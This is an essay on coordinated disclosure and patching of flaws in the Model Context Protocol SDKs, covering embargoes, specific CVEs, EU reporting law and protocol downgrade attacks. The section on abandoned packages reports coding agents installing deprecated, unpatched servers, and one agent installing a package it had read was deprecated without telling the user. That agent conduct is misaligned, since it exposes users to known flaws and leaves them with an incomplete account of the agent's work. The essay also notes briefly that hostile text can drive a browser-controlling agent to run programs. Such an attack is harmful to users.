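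A third pair of advisories might support the rule. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp package* includes a 2026 Python notice about clients that followed redirects to other websites and sent along private headers and request bodies. One of the October TypeScript advisories describes the same behaviour, including the types of redirect that caused clients to resend the body. The pair could be a joint release or another delay, depending on when in 2026 the Python notice came out.

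### Who is missed

MCP's rule covers only the official SDKs. mcp-go, an unofficial Go library, had the DNS rebinding flaw in every release before 0.56.0, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-81092* (2026). The record appeared on 27 August 2026, 147 days after the notice for the official Go SDK and almost nine months after the first two notices. An mcp-go user who read the April notice and searched their project for the official package would not have found it, and might have concluded that they were safe.

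The maintainers can't be expected to test every library, but they could keep a list of the larger unofficial ones and contact their developers shortly before publication. CERT/CC recommends setting up these communication channels in advance, because building them during a live case takes time and leads to mistakes. Developers of an unofficial SDK could ask to be on the list.

Fixes are harder to coordinate for private servers, because a company that has written its own server for internal use appears in no registry and nobody outside can notify it. The five organisations whose servers had the request-forgery flaw heard of it because Mohiuddin examined each one, and a coordinator could not do that for thousands. CERT/CC accepts that when many downstream vendors are unknown, publication is the way to find them. Publication will take some of them by surprise, but it may produce contacts for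 the next case. If unknown vendors serve many users, CERT/CC regards that as a reason for a shorter embargo, since those users gain nothing from the secrecy.

An abandoned package has no active maintainer to coordinate a fix with. *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (Zorz, 2026) reports an AI-specific version of this problem, described by the security company Glow. When developers asked coding agents to set up an MCP server, some agents chose a deprecated package whose name they apparently remembered from training data. In one case, an agent chose an archived reference server from Anthropic over the server GitHub maintains. Glow found the pattern in several products, with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

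In 98% of the sessions that Glow studied, the agent seems to have supplied the old name itself. Glow looked only at sessions where a deprecated server came up, so this figure doesn't measure how often agents choose badly overall. The download figures give a better idea of scale. Developers and automated systems have downloaded the deprecated packages more than 17.3 million times since July 2025, and five are among the hundred most popular MCP packages on npm, the main JavaScript registry.

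Glow found four high-severity flaws in the archived servers. The worst is in a server that controls a web browser, where hostile text can lead the agent to run any program on the machine. The maintainers closed Glow's report as out of scope because they had archived the server in May 2025. They offered to consider a deprecation warning on npm, but a deprecated package still installs. One agent read that a package was deprecated, installed it anyway and didn't tell the user. Nobody has yet seen attackers use these flaws.

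The four flaws have no CVE IDs, so scanners have nothing to match. IDs could be assigned without a patch, with "remove this package" as the remedy, which would give administrators something to search for. However, scanners usually check a project's list of dependencies, and agents often start these servers directly from npm without recording them there. Nadav Claude Cohen, a researcher at Glow, describes several other possible fixes. The makers of coding agents could block deprecated servers or warn about them, but this works only if every maker does it. Model makers could update their models' knowledge, though he thinks the expense makes that unlikely. The packages' owners could also repair the bugs, which in his view is the only fix that would protect people who keep using the servers. One last security release for the most popular packages seems reasonable to ask of a project with MCP's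 resources.

### Embargo length when attackers have AI

AI makes it more likely that somebody else will find a flaw while it is still secret, as the surge in CVE records in 2026 suggests, so there is reason to shorten the embargo. Once a patch is public, AI can also help attackers work out from the changed code how to attack programs that lack it. This is mostly a reason to release the patches for all SDKs on the same date, because a patch for one SDK can reveal the flaw in the others.

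If an outsider has probability *p* of finding or hearing of the flaw in any given week, and the weeks are independent, the flaw stays secret for *n* weeks with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The values of *p* below are illustrations, not measurements.

| Chance of discovery per week | Survives 3 weeks | Survives 13 weeks (about 90 days) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 94% | 77% |
| 10% | 73% | 25% |

A 90-day embargo is a reasonable risk at the lower rate, but at the higher rate it will probably fail, possibly unnoticed. CERT/CC recommends reconsidering the disclosure date whenever a second person reports the same flaw. This is sensible because a second report is almost the only direct evidence of *p* that a vendor gets.

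A short embargo, however, exposes users whose vendors haven't finished their patches. Makers of devices affected by KRACK had 49 days after CERT/CC's notice, and many devices still lacked a patch on the day of publication. Missing the date is worse for vendors now than it was in 2017 if attackers need only hours to write an exploit. But AI also speeds up repairs. Adding a missing header check to five SDKs is a small job for a coding agent, while people take longer to read the report, review the change and agree on a date.

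In October 2026, an embargo on two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, broke before the fixes were released. Security researchers had reported the flaws after auditing PHP with models from OpenAI and Google, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026), and the project released emergency fixes on 21 October. Many people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit the flaws before sites were patched, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily restricted access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). By 26 October, attacks had succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

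The outcome was better than many had expected, and it suggests that a leak needn't be a disaster if a fix is nearly ready and operators react quickly. It's unclear whether the fix or the quick reaction mattered more, or whether the attackers were simply slower than people feared. PHP was also an easier case than MCP would be, because one project could issue the fix and the operators of large sites knew they were running PHP. Many companies would have trouble listing their MCP servers within a day, let alone switching off the vulnerable ones.

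When several official MCP SDKs share a flaw, an embargo of two to four weeks seems about right, with all the fixes released on the same day. The maintainers could tell the other SDK teams at once, tell the larger unofficial libraries and a few major hosts about a week before the embargo ends, and announce the release date publicly a few days ahead, as OpenSSL did. If one SDK's fix isn't ready by the release date, its users should still get instructions for switching off the vulnerable feature. A flaw that requires a new protocol revision could need a longer embargo, but the SDKs can often ship a temporary block first.

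### The Cyber Resilience Act

Since 11 September 2026, European law has set deadlines of its own. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) covers products with digital elements, including most commercial software, and its reporting duties also apply to products already on the market. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it must send:

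- an early warning within 24 hours of learning of it;
- a fuller notification within 72 hours, with what it knows of the flaw and any available countermeasures;
- a final report within 14 days after a fix or mitigation becomes available.

The reports go through a single platform to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also inform affected users. Severe security incidents have the same 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines, but the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notification.

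The act has lighter rules for open-source software stewards, organisations that support the development of free software for commercial use without being its manufacturer. The Linux Foundation would probably be one for MCP's SDKs. Stewards must have a cybersecurity policy that encourages voluntary reporting of vulnerabilities, cooperate with the authorities, and report actively exploited flaws to the extent that they are involved in developing the product. They are exempt from the act's fines. The article that sets out these duties isn't among the provisions that apply early, so on a plain reading the duties begin on 11 December 2027, along with most of the act.

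The law conflicts with embargoes less than one might expect. The reporting deadline runs from evidence that attackers are using the flaw, not from a researcher's report, and CERT/CC would end the embargo at that point anyway. The early warning goes to the authorities, not the public, and the national team can delay passing it on when a coordinated disclosure is under way. The flaws in the task and DNS rebinding advisories would have required a report only if a manufacturer had learned of real attacks. The MCP specification is a document, not a product, so a flaw in its text becomes reportable only through the software that implements it.

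From December 2027, the act also requires manufacturers to have a coordinated disclosure policy. A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component, including an open-source one, must report it to the component's maintainers and share any fix it has written. A manufacturer that fixes a vulnerability in its own copy of an MCP SDK will therefore be legally required to tell the SDK's maintainers, who can then check the SDKs in other languages.

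## Patching SDKs and sample code

Releasing every patch on the same day helps only if installing the patch fixes the flaw. For three of the five flaws that MCP's TypeScript team disclosed on 20 October 2026, developers also had to change their own code or settings. One of the three was nearly a repeat of a flaw the team had fixed in February.

### A reply sent to the wrong client

MCP's messages use JSON-RPC, in which each request has an ID and the reply carries the same ID. By default, clients built with the official TypeScript SDK number their requests from 0. Two clients that connect at the same time will both send a request 0, which causes no trouble as long as the server keeps their connections separate.

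A server built with this SDK has a server object, which holds the tools, and a transport object, which receives HTTP requests and returns the replies. The transport keeps a table showing which connection is waiting for which request ID. If the developer creates one transport at startup and uses it for everybody, all the clients share that table, as GitHub's *@modelcontextprotocol/sdk has cross-client data leak via shared server/transport instance reuse* (2026) explains. Suppose Alice asks for her payslip, and Ben asks for the weather before the payslip is ready:

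| Event | Table entry for request 0 |
|---|---|
| Alice's request arrives | Alice's connection |
| Ben's request arrives | Ben's connection |
| Alice's payslip is ready | Ben's connection, so the payslip goes to Ben |

Both clients have behaved normally. Ben's client is waiting for a reply to its own request 0, so it accepts the payslip. Alice can't receive a reply because her connection is no longer in the table.

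In a second version of the flaw, each client has its own transport, but the clients share a server object that stores only the most recent connection. Progress updates and requests the server sends while a tool is running can then go to the wrong client, so Ben might be asked to confirm something that Alice started. Final results can also go to the wrong client, depending on the order of events.

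A developer who tests with a single client will never see either problem, because both occur only when clients collide with each other. Servers that create new copies of both objects for each request or session are safe.

Version 1.26.0 of the SDK fixed the February flaw, CVE-2026-25536. A server object now rejects a second connection while the first is open, and a transport without sessions rejects a second request. The advisory links to two public issues in the project's tracker, numbers 204 and 243. They probably date from April 2025 or earlier, judging by the numbering in Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / modelcontextprotocol/typescript-sdk issues and pull requests*. If they described the misdirected replies, anyone could have read about the flaw about ten months before the advisory.

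### The same flaw in the 2.x line

CVE-2026-111770, one of the October flaws, affects versions 2.0.0 to 2.2.0 of the SDK's new server package. Cornelißen describes the same cause. Clients number their requests from 0, so when they share a server or transport object, one client's answer goes to another. The 1.x line has been safe since 1.26.0. Version 2.3.0, released 240 days after the February advisory, made the 2.x line refuse shared objects in the same two ways.

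So the 2.x line lacked a protection that the 1.x line already had. It's unclear whether the February fix never reached the new code or a later rewrite removed it. The maintainers had the chance to notice, though, because the February advisory illustrates the flaw with a link to the project's main branch, in the directory layout that 2.x uses. Whoever wrote the advisory seems to have had the future 2.x code open.

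Scanners were little help because the 2.x packages have new names. The record for CVE-2026-25536 lists only the old package, so a scanner relying on that record would not flag the new one.

GitHub describes the February flaw as most common in stateless deployments, where no session separates one client from another. The 2.x line, the SDK's version for the July 2026 revision, lacked the protection just as that revision removed sessions and moved everyone towards stateless deployments.

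### Unsafe code in the official samples

Many developers probably got the unsafe pattern from the project itself. The SDK has small add-on packages for Express, Hono, Fastify and Node, which are popular for running JavaScript web servers. According to Cornelißen, the sample code in all four READMEs created the shared object once at startup. Model Context Protocol's *MCP TypeScript SDK (V2)* lists "safe defaults for common deployment pitfalls" among the purposes of these packages.

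The project's documentation site showed the correct approach. Model Context Protocol's *Serve with Express* and *Serve with Fastify* both give the SDK a function that builds a new server whenever it needs one. Whether a developer's code was safe therefore depended on which official page they followed.

The difference between sharing one server and building one for each request is easy to miss in code. Cloudflare's *Migrate to MCP SDK v2* tells developers to replace `createMcpHandler(createServer())` with `createMcpHandler(createServer)`. The old form passes in a single server, while the new form passes in the function, so the SDK can build a server for each request. Cloudflare's old sample was safe because it ran that line for every request. If it had run only once, at startup, all clients would have shared one server.

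The maintainers corrected the READMEs along with the code, but they can't correct the copies that developers had already pasted into their own programs. Coding agents may also keep reproducing the old samples from memory, much as the agents that Zorz described kept installing deprecated packages, although nobody seems to have measured this. Since version 2.4.0, the project has offered its upgrade guide as a skill, a set of instructions that a coding agent can load, which should help, but only if developers install it.

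### Refusing the unsafe pattern

With the October fix for misdirected replies, the SDK fails closed, which means that it refuses the unsafe operation instead of carrying it out. This protects the clients of every server that updates, including servers whose operators never read the advisory. The cost is that a server which shares objects stops working properly. Releasebot's *MCP TypeScript SDK Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces the project's own notes, sets out how each kind of sharing fails:

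| What the program shares | What fails after the update |
|---|---|
| One transport without sessions | The second request |
| One server object, with a new transport for each request | The second request, or only overlapping requests if the program closes the transport after each reply |
| One server object, returned repeatedly by a function that should build new ones | Only requests that overlap |
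| One server object for all sessions | The second session |

In every case, a single trial request succeeds after the operator installs the update. In the third case, even a long series of requests succeeds if each finishes before the next begins. The server then fails in production when two people use it at once, and the client receives only a generic internal error. The reason for the failure goes to an error callback that the developer may not have set up.

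The severity of the failure depends on the web server. Express 5, Fastify and Hono return an error and keep running. A bare Node server without its own error handling shuts down, so two ordinary users could crash it.

An outage is still better than sending payslips to strangers, but an operator in a hurry may go back to version 2.2.0, which would end the outage and bring back the leak. To discourage this, the maintainers sensibly included the fix in the error message for a reused transport, which is to create a new transport for each request. In the same release, they also greatly reduced the computation needed to build a server by no longer converting every tool's schema in advance.

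Patching an SDK can also break third-party libraries. Versions of Vercel's mcp-handler before 1.1.0 reused a transport, so they stopped working with SDK version 1.26.0. According to its GitHub advisory, this "effectively forces the upgrade" of mcp-handler too.

The SDK could perhaps instead have given each incoming request its own internal number and translated it back to the client's ID in the reply. Two requests numbered 0 would then never have collided, and existing servers would have kept working. But this alone wouldn't have fixed the shared server object, which also has to send progress updates and questions to the right client, and it would have been a larger change to make under embargo.

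The fix for CVE-2026-111769, a flaw that let redirects carry private headers and login secrets to other websites, is a better compromise where one is available. Clients now follow redirects only within the same origin (the same scheme, host and port), apart from an upgrade from HTTP to HTTPS on the same host. This protects everyone by default, and developers of the few programs that depend on redirects to other hosts can restore the old behaviour with a documented setting, `redirectPolicy: 'follow'`. Cornelißen adds that anyone who can't rule out an earlier leak should replace the keys involved, because the update doesn't protect keys that have already leaked.

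### Checks that are off by default

For the other two flaws, the maintainers added a protection but disabled it by default. Existing servers keep working after the update but are still vulnerable.

#### Token audience

CVE-2026-111771 is a flaw in how the SDK checked login tokens. A company's login service may issue tokens for several programs, such as a calendar and an MCP server. Each token can name its audience, the program it is meant for. The SDK didn't compare the audience with the server's own identity, so the MCP server also accepted tokens meant for the calendar. Anyone who ran or broke into the calendar could collect its users' tokens and present them to the MCP server.

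Servers were already supposed to prevent this. Model Context Protocol's *Security Considerations* requires clients to name the intended server when they request a token, and servers to validate that each token was "specifically issued for their use". In June 2025, Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) explicitly forbade "token passthrough", in which a server accepts tokens without checking that they were issued for it and passes them on to another service. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), in the July 2026 revision, still has a section on validating a token's audience. The TypeScript SDK added its optional check on 2 October 2026, more than 15 months after the June 2025 revision.

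Developers using the SDK could still follow the rule, because they write the function that verifies tokens and could check the audience there. But they could easily assume that the SDK's login check covered everything the specification required. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, warns that older servers may not have kept up with the changes, and in this case an official SDK hadn't either.

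There is a reasonable case for leaving the check off. The SDK can't determine which name the login service uses for a given server, and some login services don't support the feature that puts that name into the token. Guessing would lock out legitimate users. But the next major version could make the developer choose, by requiring either an expected audience or an explicit statement that the server doesn't check one. Until then, a warning at startup, like the one Google added to its Toolbox, would be a small improvement.

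To turn the check on, a developer sets the `expectedResource` option and has the verification function report the token's audience. If they make only the first change, the server rejects every token, so the mistake is obvious. Servers that use Express can fail less visibly, because version 2.0.1 of the Express add-on doesn't pass the option on. The audience then goes unchecked even though the code sets the option. TypeScript's type checker will usually report this mistake, but developers writing plain JavaScript won't get that warning.

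The comparison also relies on the login service naming audiences precisely. GitHub's *FastMCP OAuth Proxy token reuse across MCP servers* (2026) describes a login proxy that issued tokens for a general base address instead of the particular server the client had named. Two servers under the same base address could then accept each other's tokens even if both checked the audience.

#### Input size

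CVE-2026-111768 lets an unauthenticated attacker crash a server with one request. The SDK limits requests to 4 MiB by default, but it didn't limit the number of elements in a request. A list of one-digit numbers takes about two bytes per element, so 4 MiB holds roughly two million elements. Checking them all against the tool's schema can use up the server's memory.

The new option, `maxToolInputElements`, rejects an oversized call before that check begins, so the server keeps running. It too is off by default, but the argument for that is weaker here because, while the right audience differs for every server, very few tools need a million inputs. The maintainers could have set a generous limit, say 100,000, and let developers who need more raise it. The 2.x handler already works this way, allowing 1,024 open subscriptions by default. A default limit would have broken a few unusual tools,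 but without one, every server is exposed until its developer sets the option.

#### A hidden warning in the Python SDK

The Python team made a similar choice in September. *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that a malicious MCP server could direct a client to a false login service and collect its credentials. The update fixes this for interactive logins. For two components that log in without a person present, according to the advisory, "upgrading changes nothing until you also pass issuer=", a setting that names the genuine login service.

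Version 1.30.0 warns developers who haven't set it, but with a deprecation warning, which Python hides by default. Developers are most likely to miss the warning in programs that run unattended, which are also the ones that still need the change.

#### Telling whether the update helped

A version number can't show whether an optional check is on, so scanners will treat a server on version 1.32.0 as fixed even if its developer has set neither option. An operator has to test the behaviour, preferably on a copy of the server:

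| Flaw | Effect of the update alone | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Misdirected replies (CVE-2026-111770) | Stops the leak, but breaks servers that share objects | Two clients make slow calls at the same time, and each should get its own answer without an error |
| Wrong audience (CVE-2026-111771) | None | The server should reject a valid token issued for another service and accept one issued for itself |
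| Too many elements (CVE-2026-111768) | None | A call slightly over the intended limit should return an error that names the limit |
| Redirects (CVE-2026-111769) | Stops the leak | The client should refuse a redirect to a different test host |

### Conformance tests for security

A conformance test checks whether an implementation follows the specification. Most tests take one client through a correct exchange, which would never reveal a reply sent to the wrong client. A test for this flaw needs two clients that both send request 0 with different inputs, and a tool slow enough for the requests to overlap. If the maintainers had written this test in February and run it on the 2.x line before release, they would probably have caught the missing protection.

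Even then, the result would depend on who built the test server. An expert would create new objects for each request, and the test would pass. The maintainers should therefore run the test on the servers in their own README files, exactly as printed, because developers copy those servers.

The audience rule is also easy to test, because the specification states it as a MUST. The tester presents a token issued for another service and checks that the server refuses it. Input size is harder to test, because the specification requires servers to validate inputs but sets no maximum size. A shared test could at most check that a server keeps running after a very large request.

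Tests can also be wrong. Under the July revision, a tool can mark a parameter for the client to repeat in an HTTP header, but not if the parameter's type is `number`. The TypeScript SDK accepted marked `number` parameters until version 2.4.0. According to the release notes, it did so only to satisfy an older conformance test, which has since been corrected. This wasn't reported as a vulnerability, but a mistaken test of a security rule could introduce the same flaw into every SDK written to pass it. Someone should review the tests against the specification at each revision.

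### When a fix is complete

Writing the code may now be the easiest part of a fix. The release notes credit Claude, Anthropic's AI model, with the changes for all five October flaws. What took longer, or got missed, was mostly the work around the code. Maintainers can reasonably call a fix complete when they can confirm the following:

1. Every package that contains the affected code has the fix. The audience option reached `server-legacy`, a package for people moving from 1.x, three days after the others.
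2. The default settings are safe. If they can't be, the software displays a visible warning until the developer makes a choice.
3. All official samples follow the safe pattern, including README files and examples in code comments. The October fix corrected both. The maintainers could also search public code for the old sample and notify the projects that copied it.
4. A conformance test fails on the last vulnerable version and passes on the fixed one. The SDK teams for other languages run it too.
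5. Every supported release line has the fix, newer lines included. The upgrade instructions also need checking for protections that get lost on the way. The guide for moving from 1.x to 2.x warns that the new handler doesn't check the Host or Origin header, so a server that relied on the old defence against DNS rebinding has to add it again.
6. The advisory states near the top whether the update is enough. It names any setting to change, gives a test that shows whether the change worked, lists the keys to replace and warns of anything the update will break. It should also come out with the release. In October the fixed versions were public for 18 days before the advisories, so operators who updated early had no security notice telling them to switch on the two new checks.

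## Issuing a new protocol version and preventing downgrade

An SDK patch is enough when only the code was wrong, but if the specification itself permits something unsafe, the maintainers have to change it too. Programs that follow the new wording then have to work alongside programs that follow the old one, probably for years. This makes downgrade attacks possible, in which an attacker forces two parties that both support the safe version to use an older, weaker one.

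### Errata, clarifications, revisions and extensions

Maintainers can change a specification in four ways. The right one depends mostly on whether older programs will still work afterwards.

| Change | A security fix that suits it | New MCP date? |
|---|---|---|
| Erratum | An example omits a check that the text requires | No |
| Clarification | The text is vague, and careful developers already do the safe thing | No, if older programs still work |
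| New revision | The safe behaviour makes older programs fail | Yes |
| Extension | Some programs need a new, optional exchange of messages | No, extensions have their own versions |

Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the changelog of the July revision, includes a typical erratum for the machine-readable schema, which had allowed only whole numbers in some fields where the maintainers meant to allow any number.

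Clarifications need more care because they can create new duties. The changelog lists an entry to "clarify" that a client's credentials belong to the login service that issued them. But the entry requires clients to store credentials under the issuer's identifier, forbids them to reuse credentials with another service, and requires them to register again if the service changes. Developers who had interpreted the older text differently must now change their code.

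MCP's maintainers would also like clients to reject any login reply that doesn't name the service it came from. Some login services don't include the name yet, so requiring it immediately would lock out their users. Model Context Protocol (2026) therefore announced the rule for a future version and asked those services to start adding the name now.

An extension has its own version and maintainers, who can fix it without waiting for the next protocol revision. The July revision moved tasks into an extension and dropped `tasks/list`, because a server without sessions couldn't safely limit what the list returned. A2A 1.0 instead added a list command that returns only the tasks the caller is authorised to see, as Ghumare explains. But an extension is a poor way to fix the core protocol. If only one side supports it, that side may either reject the request or fall back to core behaviour, which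 restores the flaw. A security extension should therefore require that side to reject the request.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project changes its specification in public, so the process doesn't suit an embargo. Its guidelines require a SEP for incompatible or controversial changes, while clarifications go in an ordinary pull request. The maintainers also locked the July text about ten weeks before release so that SDK teams could test it. During those weeks, anyone who compared it with the previous version could see what had been tightened. This did little harm, because the login attacks in question were already well known. For a flaw that nobody else knows about, the maintainers should patch the SDKs under embargo, publish the advisory and only then propose new wording. If the fix had to wait for the next revision, a flaw reported the day after the July release might remain for eight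 months, until March 2027.

### Dates and semantic version numbers

Semantic versioning gives each version a major number, which rises for incompatible changes, a minor number, which rises for compatible additions, and a patch number, which rises for compatible fixes. Aries RFCs' *Semver Rules for Protocols* applies this to a family of protocols for digital-identity agents. Even if an agent has never seen the other version, it can accept messages that differ from its own version only in the patch number and reject major versions it doesn't support.

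SEP-1400 proposes semantic versions for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), according to the protocol's deprecation policy, but the July 2026 revision still uses a date as its version. Dates show which revision is newer and avoid arguments over whether a change deserves a new major number. Since MCP issues a new date only when a change breaks compatibility, a new date also shows that something broke, but not how much. The July 2026 revision removed the protocol's opening handshake, which the November 2025 revision had kept, yet a reader can't tell from the dates which revision changed more.

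Releases of the A2A specification have full version numbers, such as 1.0.0, but programs use only the major and minor numbers. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* advises against including patch numbers in requests or agent cards and requires programs to ignore them when negotiating versions. The maintainers can therefore publish a correction as 1.0.1 without disrupting running programs.

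Neither scheme shows how safe a version is. A one-line security fix needs a new major version if it breaks old clients, while a large set of new features may need only a minor one. Maintainers who want to avoid a major release may be tempted to make the fix optional.

### A stricter rule with no number of its own

Model Context Protocol's *Versioning* sets the rule that compatible edits keep the same version date. This is sensible for most edits, because a corrected example shouldn't make thousands of programs renegotiate.

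Changing the version date only for incompatible edits works badly when the edit tightens a security requirement. Suppose the maintainers adopt the wording from Syed's draft, under which a server that follows a redirect MUST check the new destination. No message changes, and every existing client still works with a server that follows the rule. The edit therefore looks compatible, and the date stays at 2026-07-28. Two servers can then correctly declare the same version even though only one of them checks redirects. A client can't use the version to request the safer one, and an advisory can't name a fixed revision.

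Arguably, a new MUST is never backward compatible, because it makes some conforming servers non-conforming. MCP's versioning page doesn't define compatibility precisely enough to settle this. If a new MUST is always incompatible, every tightened requirement needs a new dated protocol version, and operators may wait months for it.

A2A's patch number lets people cite 1.0.1 in an advisory or a contract, but programs can't request that version. For MCP, a numbered list of security changes under each dated version would serve the same purpose with little work. A named conformance test would help operators more, because it would check how a server behaves instead of relying on the version it declares. MCP already requires a matching test before a SEP that changes the standard can become final. That requirement doesn't cover clarifications made through an ordinary pull request, which also don't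 get a new version date.

### How two programs agree on a version

Until July 2026, an MCP client and server settled the version once, at the start of a connection:

1. The client sent an `initialize` request with the version it wanted, its name and its capabilities.
2. The server replied with that version, or with another that it supported.
3. The client accepted and confirmed that it was ready, or it disconnected.
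4. Both sides kept to the agreed version for the rest of the session. Over HTTP, the server could issue a session ID, which the client then repeated on each request.

Under the current revision there is no opening exchange. Model Context Protocol's *Versioning and Compatibility* (2026) describes what replaced it:

1. The client sends its actual request, such as a tool call, with the protocol version in the request's metadata and, over HTTP, in a header as well.
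2. A server that supports the version answers. Any other server MUST return an error that lists the versions it supports.
3. The client should choose a version from the list and retry, or tell the user that none fits.

A client can check a server's supported versions beforehand by calling `server/discover`, which every server must offer. A server may also refuse a version it recognizes, so an operator can disable an old revision without changing any client.

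The two procedures are incompatible, so many programs, which the specification calls "dual-era", will support both for a while. Over HTTP, a dual-era client tries a modern request first. If it gets an error that it doesn't recognise as modern, it falls back to `initialize`, and may then fall back to an even older, deprecated transport. Over stdio, it calls `server/discover` and falls back if it gets an unfamiliar error or no answer. A client that supports only older revisions can't switch to the modern procedure, so a server that no longer supports those revisions can do little more than list its supported versions in the error.

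In A2A, the client starts from the agent card:

1. The client reads the card's ordered list of interfaces. Each entry gives an address, a message format and a protocol version, and the client takes the first one it can use.
2. It sends an `A2A-Version` header, such as 1.0, with every request.
3. The agent must follow the rules of that version or return an error. If the header is missing, the agent must assume version 0.3.

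An agent can keep supporting older clients by listing more interfaces. The sample card that Ghumare reproduces has six entries for three message formats, each in versions 1.0 and 0.3.

### POODLE and the answer from TLS

TLS encrypts most web traffic. By 2014 nearly every browser and server supported it, but many still accepted its 1996 predecessor, SSL 3.0. TLS could negotiate versions safely because both sides checked at the end of a handshake that they had seen the same messages. But some faulty servers dropped the connection when a browser offered a version they didn't know, so browsers retried with an older one.

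Möller, Duong and Kotowicz, three researchers at Google, showed in *This POODLE Bites* (2014) how an attacker on the network could abuse this habit:

1. The attacker blocks the browser's attempts to connect with TLS.
2. The browser assumes that the server is old and retries with lower versions until it reaches SSL 3.0.
3. The server accepts, because it can't distinguish a forced retry from an old browser.
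4. The attacker uses a weakness in the way SSL 3.0 pads encrypted data to recover a secret such as a login cookie, at a cost of about 256 requests per byte.

The check at the end of the handshake didn't help, since each retry was a new connection in which nobody had altered a message.

The IETF standardised a fallback signal in RFC 7507 (2015). When a browser retries with a lower version, it adds a special value to its list of ciphers. A server that receives this value and supports a newer version refuses the connection. An old server ignores the value and connects as usual. The signal protects a connection only if both the browser and the server have been updated to use it.

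Under TLS 1.3, published as RFC 8446 in 2018, a server that supports 1.3 but negotiates an older version ends the random number in its reply with eight fixed bytes, the first seven of which spell "DOWNGRD". A TLS 1.3 client that finds this marker disconnects, because it shows that the server supports a newer version. In the usual forms of key exchange, the server signs the random number, so an attacker can't remove the marker unnoticed. An older form that uses RSA encryption has no such signature, so the marker doesn't protect it.

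### Downgrade in agent protocols

A dual-era Model Context Protocol (MCP) client falls back to an older version much as browsers did in 2014, but it better resists the first step of the POODLE attack. If a server doesn't respond over HTTP, the TypeScript SDK treats this as an outage and abandons the connection, so an attacker who can only block traffic can't force a downgrade. HTTPS also stops an outsider from forging the error that triggers the fallback. A company proxy that decrypts traffic could still trigger the fallback by accident, for example by replacing the server's error with its own "400 Bad Request" page.

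If a server doesn't answer a probe over stdio, the same SDK treats the server as old. By default it doesn't retry the probe, so a dual-era server that starts slowly could end up on the old protocol even without an attacker.

One mistaken fallback could also keep a client on the old protocol indefinitely. The specification advises clients to remember which era a server belongs to, lets them keep this across restarts, and tells them to check again only if the remembered era stops working. The old era never stops working with a dual-era server, so the client has no prompt to check again. The same could happen if the client correctly recorded the old era before the server was upgraded.

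TLS's defences assume that the two ends are honest and the attacker sits between them. In MCP, the server itself may be malicious, and it can behave like an old server. The July revision requires that a server question the user only while it is handling a request from the client. Earlier revisions only recommended this. A server can avoid the rule by presenting itself as old, unless the client also enforces it for old servers. A downgrade can't disable a check that a program applies to every version, so SDKs should tie as few checks as possible to the negotiated version.

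Developers can prevent a client from falling back to an older protocol version. Model Context Protocol's *Protocol versions* documents a TypeScript mode that pins one version and fails with an error if the server doesn't offer it. The protocol's Python SDK can also pin a version, but by default it probes the server and then tries the old handshake. That default is reasonable while many servers are old, but a host that connects to a known, up-to-date server with access to sensitive data should pin the version.

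A2A's specification advises clients that need the latest features to request a specific version and avoid automatic fallback. Its stated reason is to prevent silent loss of functionality, but the advice also helps security. Anyone who could alter the agent card could delete its 1.0 entries. Signed cards protect against this because the signature covers the list of versions, but the client must require a signature, or an attacker could remove it. An old card that listed only 0.3 might also still pass the check, because a signature proves who issued the card but not that it is current. A proxy could also turn a 1.0 request into a 0.3 request by removing the version header, but this is less of a concern because 1.0 renamed the methods, so many such requests would fail outright.

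AG-UI, a protocol that connects agents to user interfaces, comes closest to the intent of the TLS marker. Its draft *Versioning and Compatibility* requires each side to declare the version it speaks, and the agent's side must state its own version rather than repeat the other's. The draft also requires a warning to the developer whenever translation for an older party loses meaningful content. The wording isn't final, and the draft doesn't require the declarations to be signed.

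| Protocol | Nearest thing to a downgrade defence | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| TLS 1.3 | Signed marker in the server's reply | No protection with the older RSA key exchange |
| MCP 2026-07-28 | Clients can pin a version | Clients that fall back get no sign that the server supports something newer |
| A2A 1.0 | Signed agent card with a list of versions | An outdated card may still verify |
| AG-UI (draft) | Each side declares its own version | Unsigned declarations |

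MCP could add much of the downgrade protection it lacks with a small change. A dual-era server could include its full list of versions in its reply to `initialize`, and a client that found a modern version there could detect that it had fallen back unnecessarily. Without a signature, this wouldn't stop a hostile proxy, but it would catch downgrades caused by slow starts, replaced error pages and outdated cached information about the server, which are probably more common.

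### MCP's authorization rules, revision by revision

MCP launched without authorization rules, and every later revision has added some. Dhamsania traces these additions through the project's changelogs. The last column of the table below lists what a program may still accept if its developer implemented no revision after that one.

| Revision | What it added | Problem it addressed | What a program may still accept |
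|---|---|---|---|
| 2024-11-05 | Nothing | None | Requests from anyone, if the developer added no login |
| 2025-03-26 | A framework based on OAuth 2.1 | Missing or improvised logins | Tokens meant for another service |
| 2025-06-18 | Clients name the server a token is for | A malicious server obtaining tokens for other services | Tokens with more permissions than the task needs |
| 2025-11-25 | Permission requests in stages, and client identity documents as the recommended form of registration | Overly broad permissions, and clients that are hard to identify | A login reply from the wrong service |
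| 2026-07-28 | Check of the issuer's name, and credentials tied to their issuer | Mix-up between login services | A login reply that names no issuer |

A mix-up attack exploits a client that uses several login services, one of them malicious. The malicious service redirects the user to an honest one. The user logs in there, but the client treats the reply as coming from the malicious service and sends that service the login code. The reply can now include an `iss` parameter naming the service that issued it, so the client can detect the mismatch. The maintainers consider this attack more common in MCP than elsewhere because one client typically connects to many servers.

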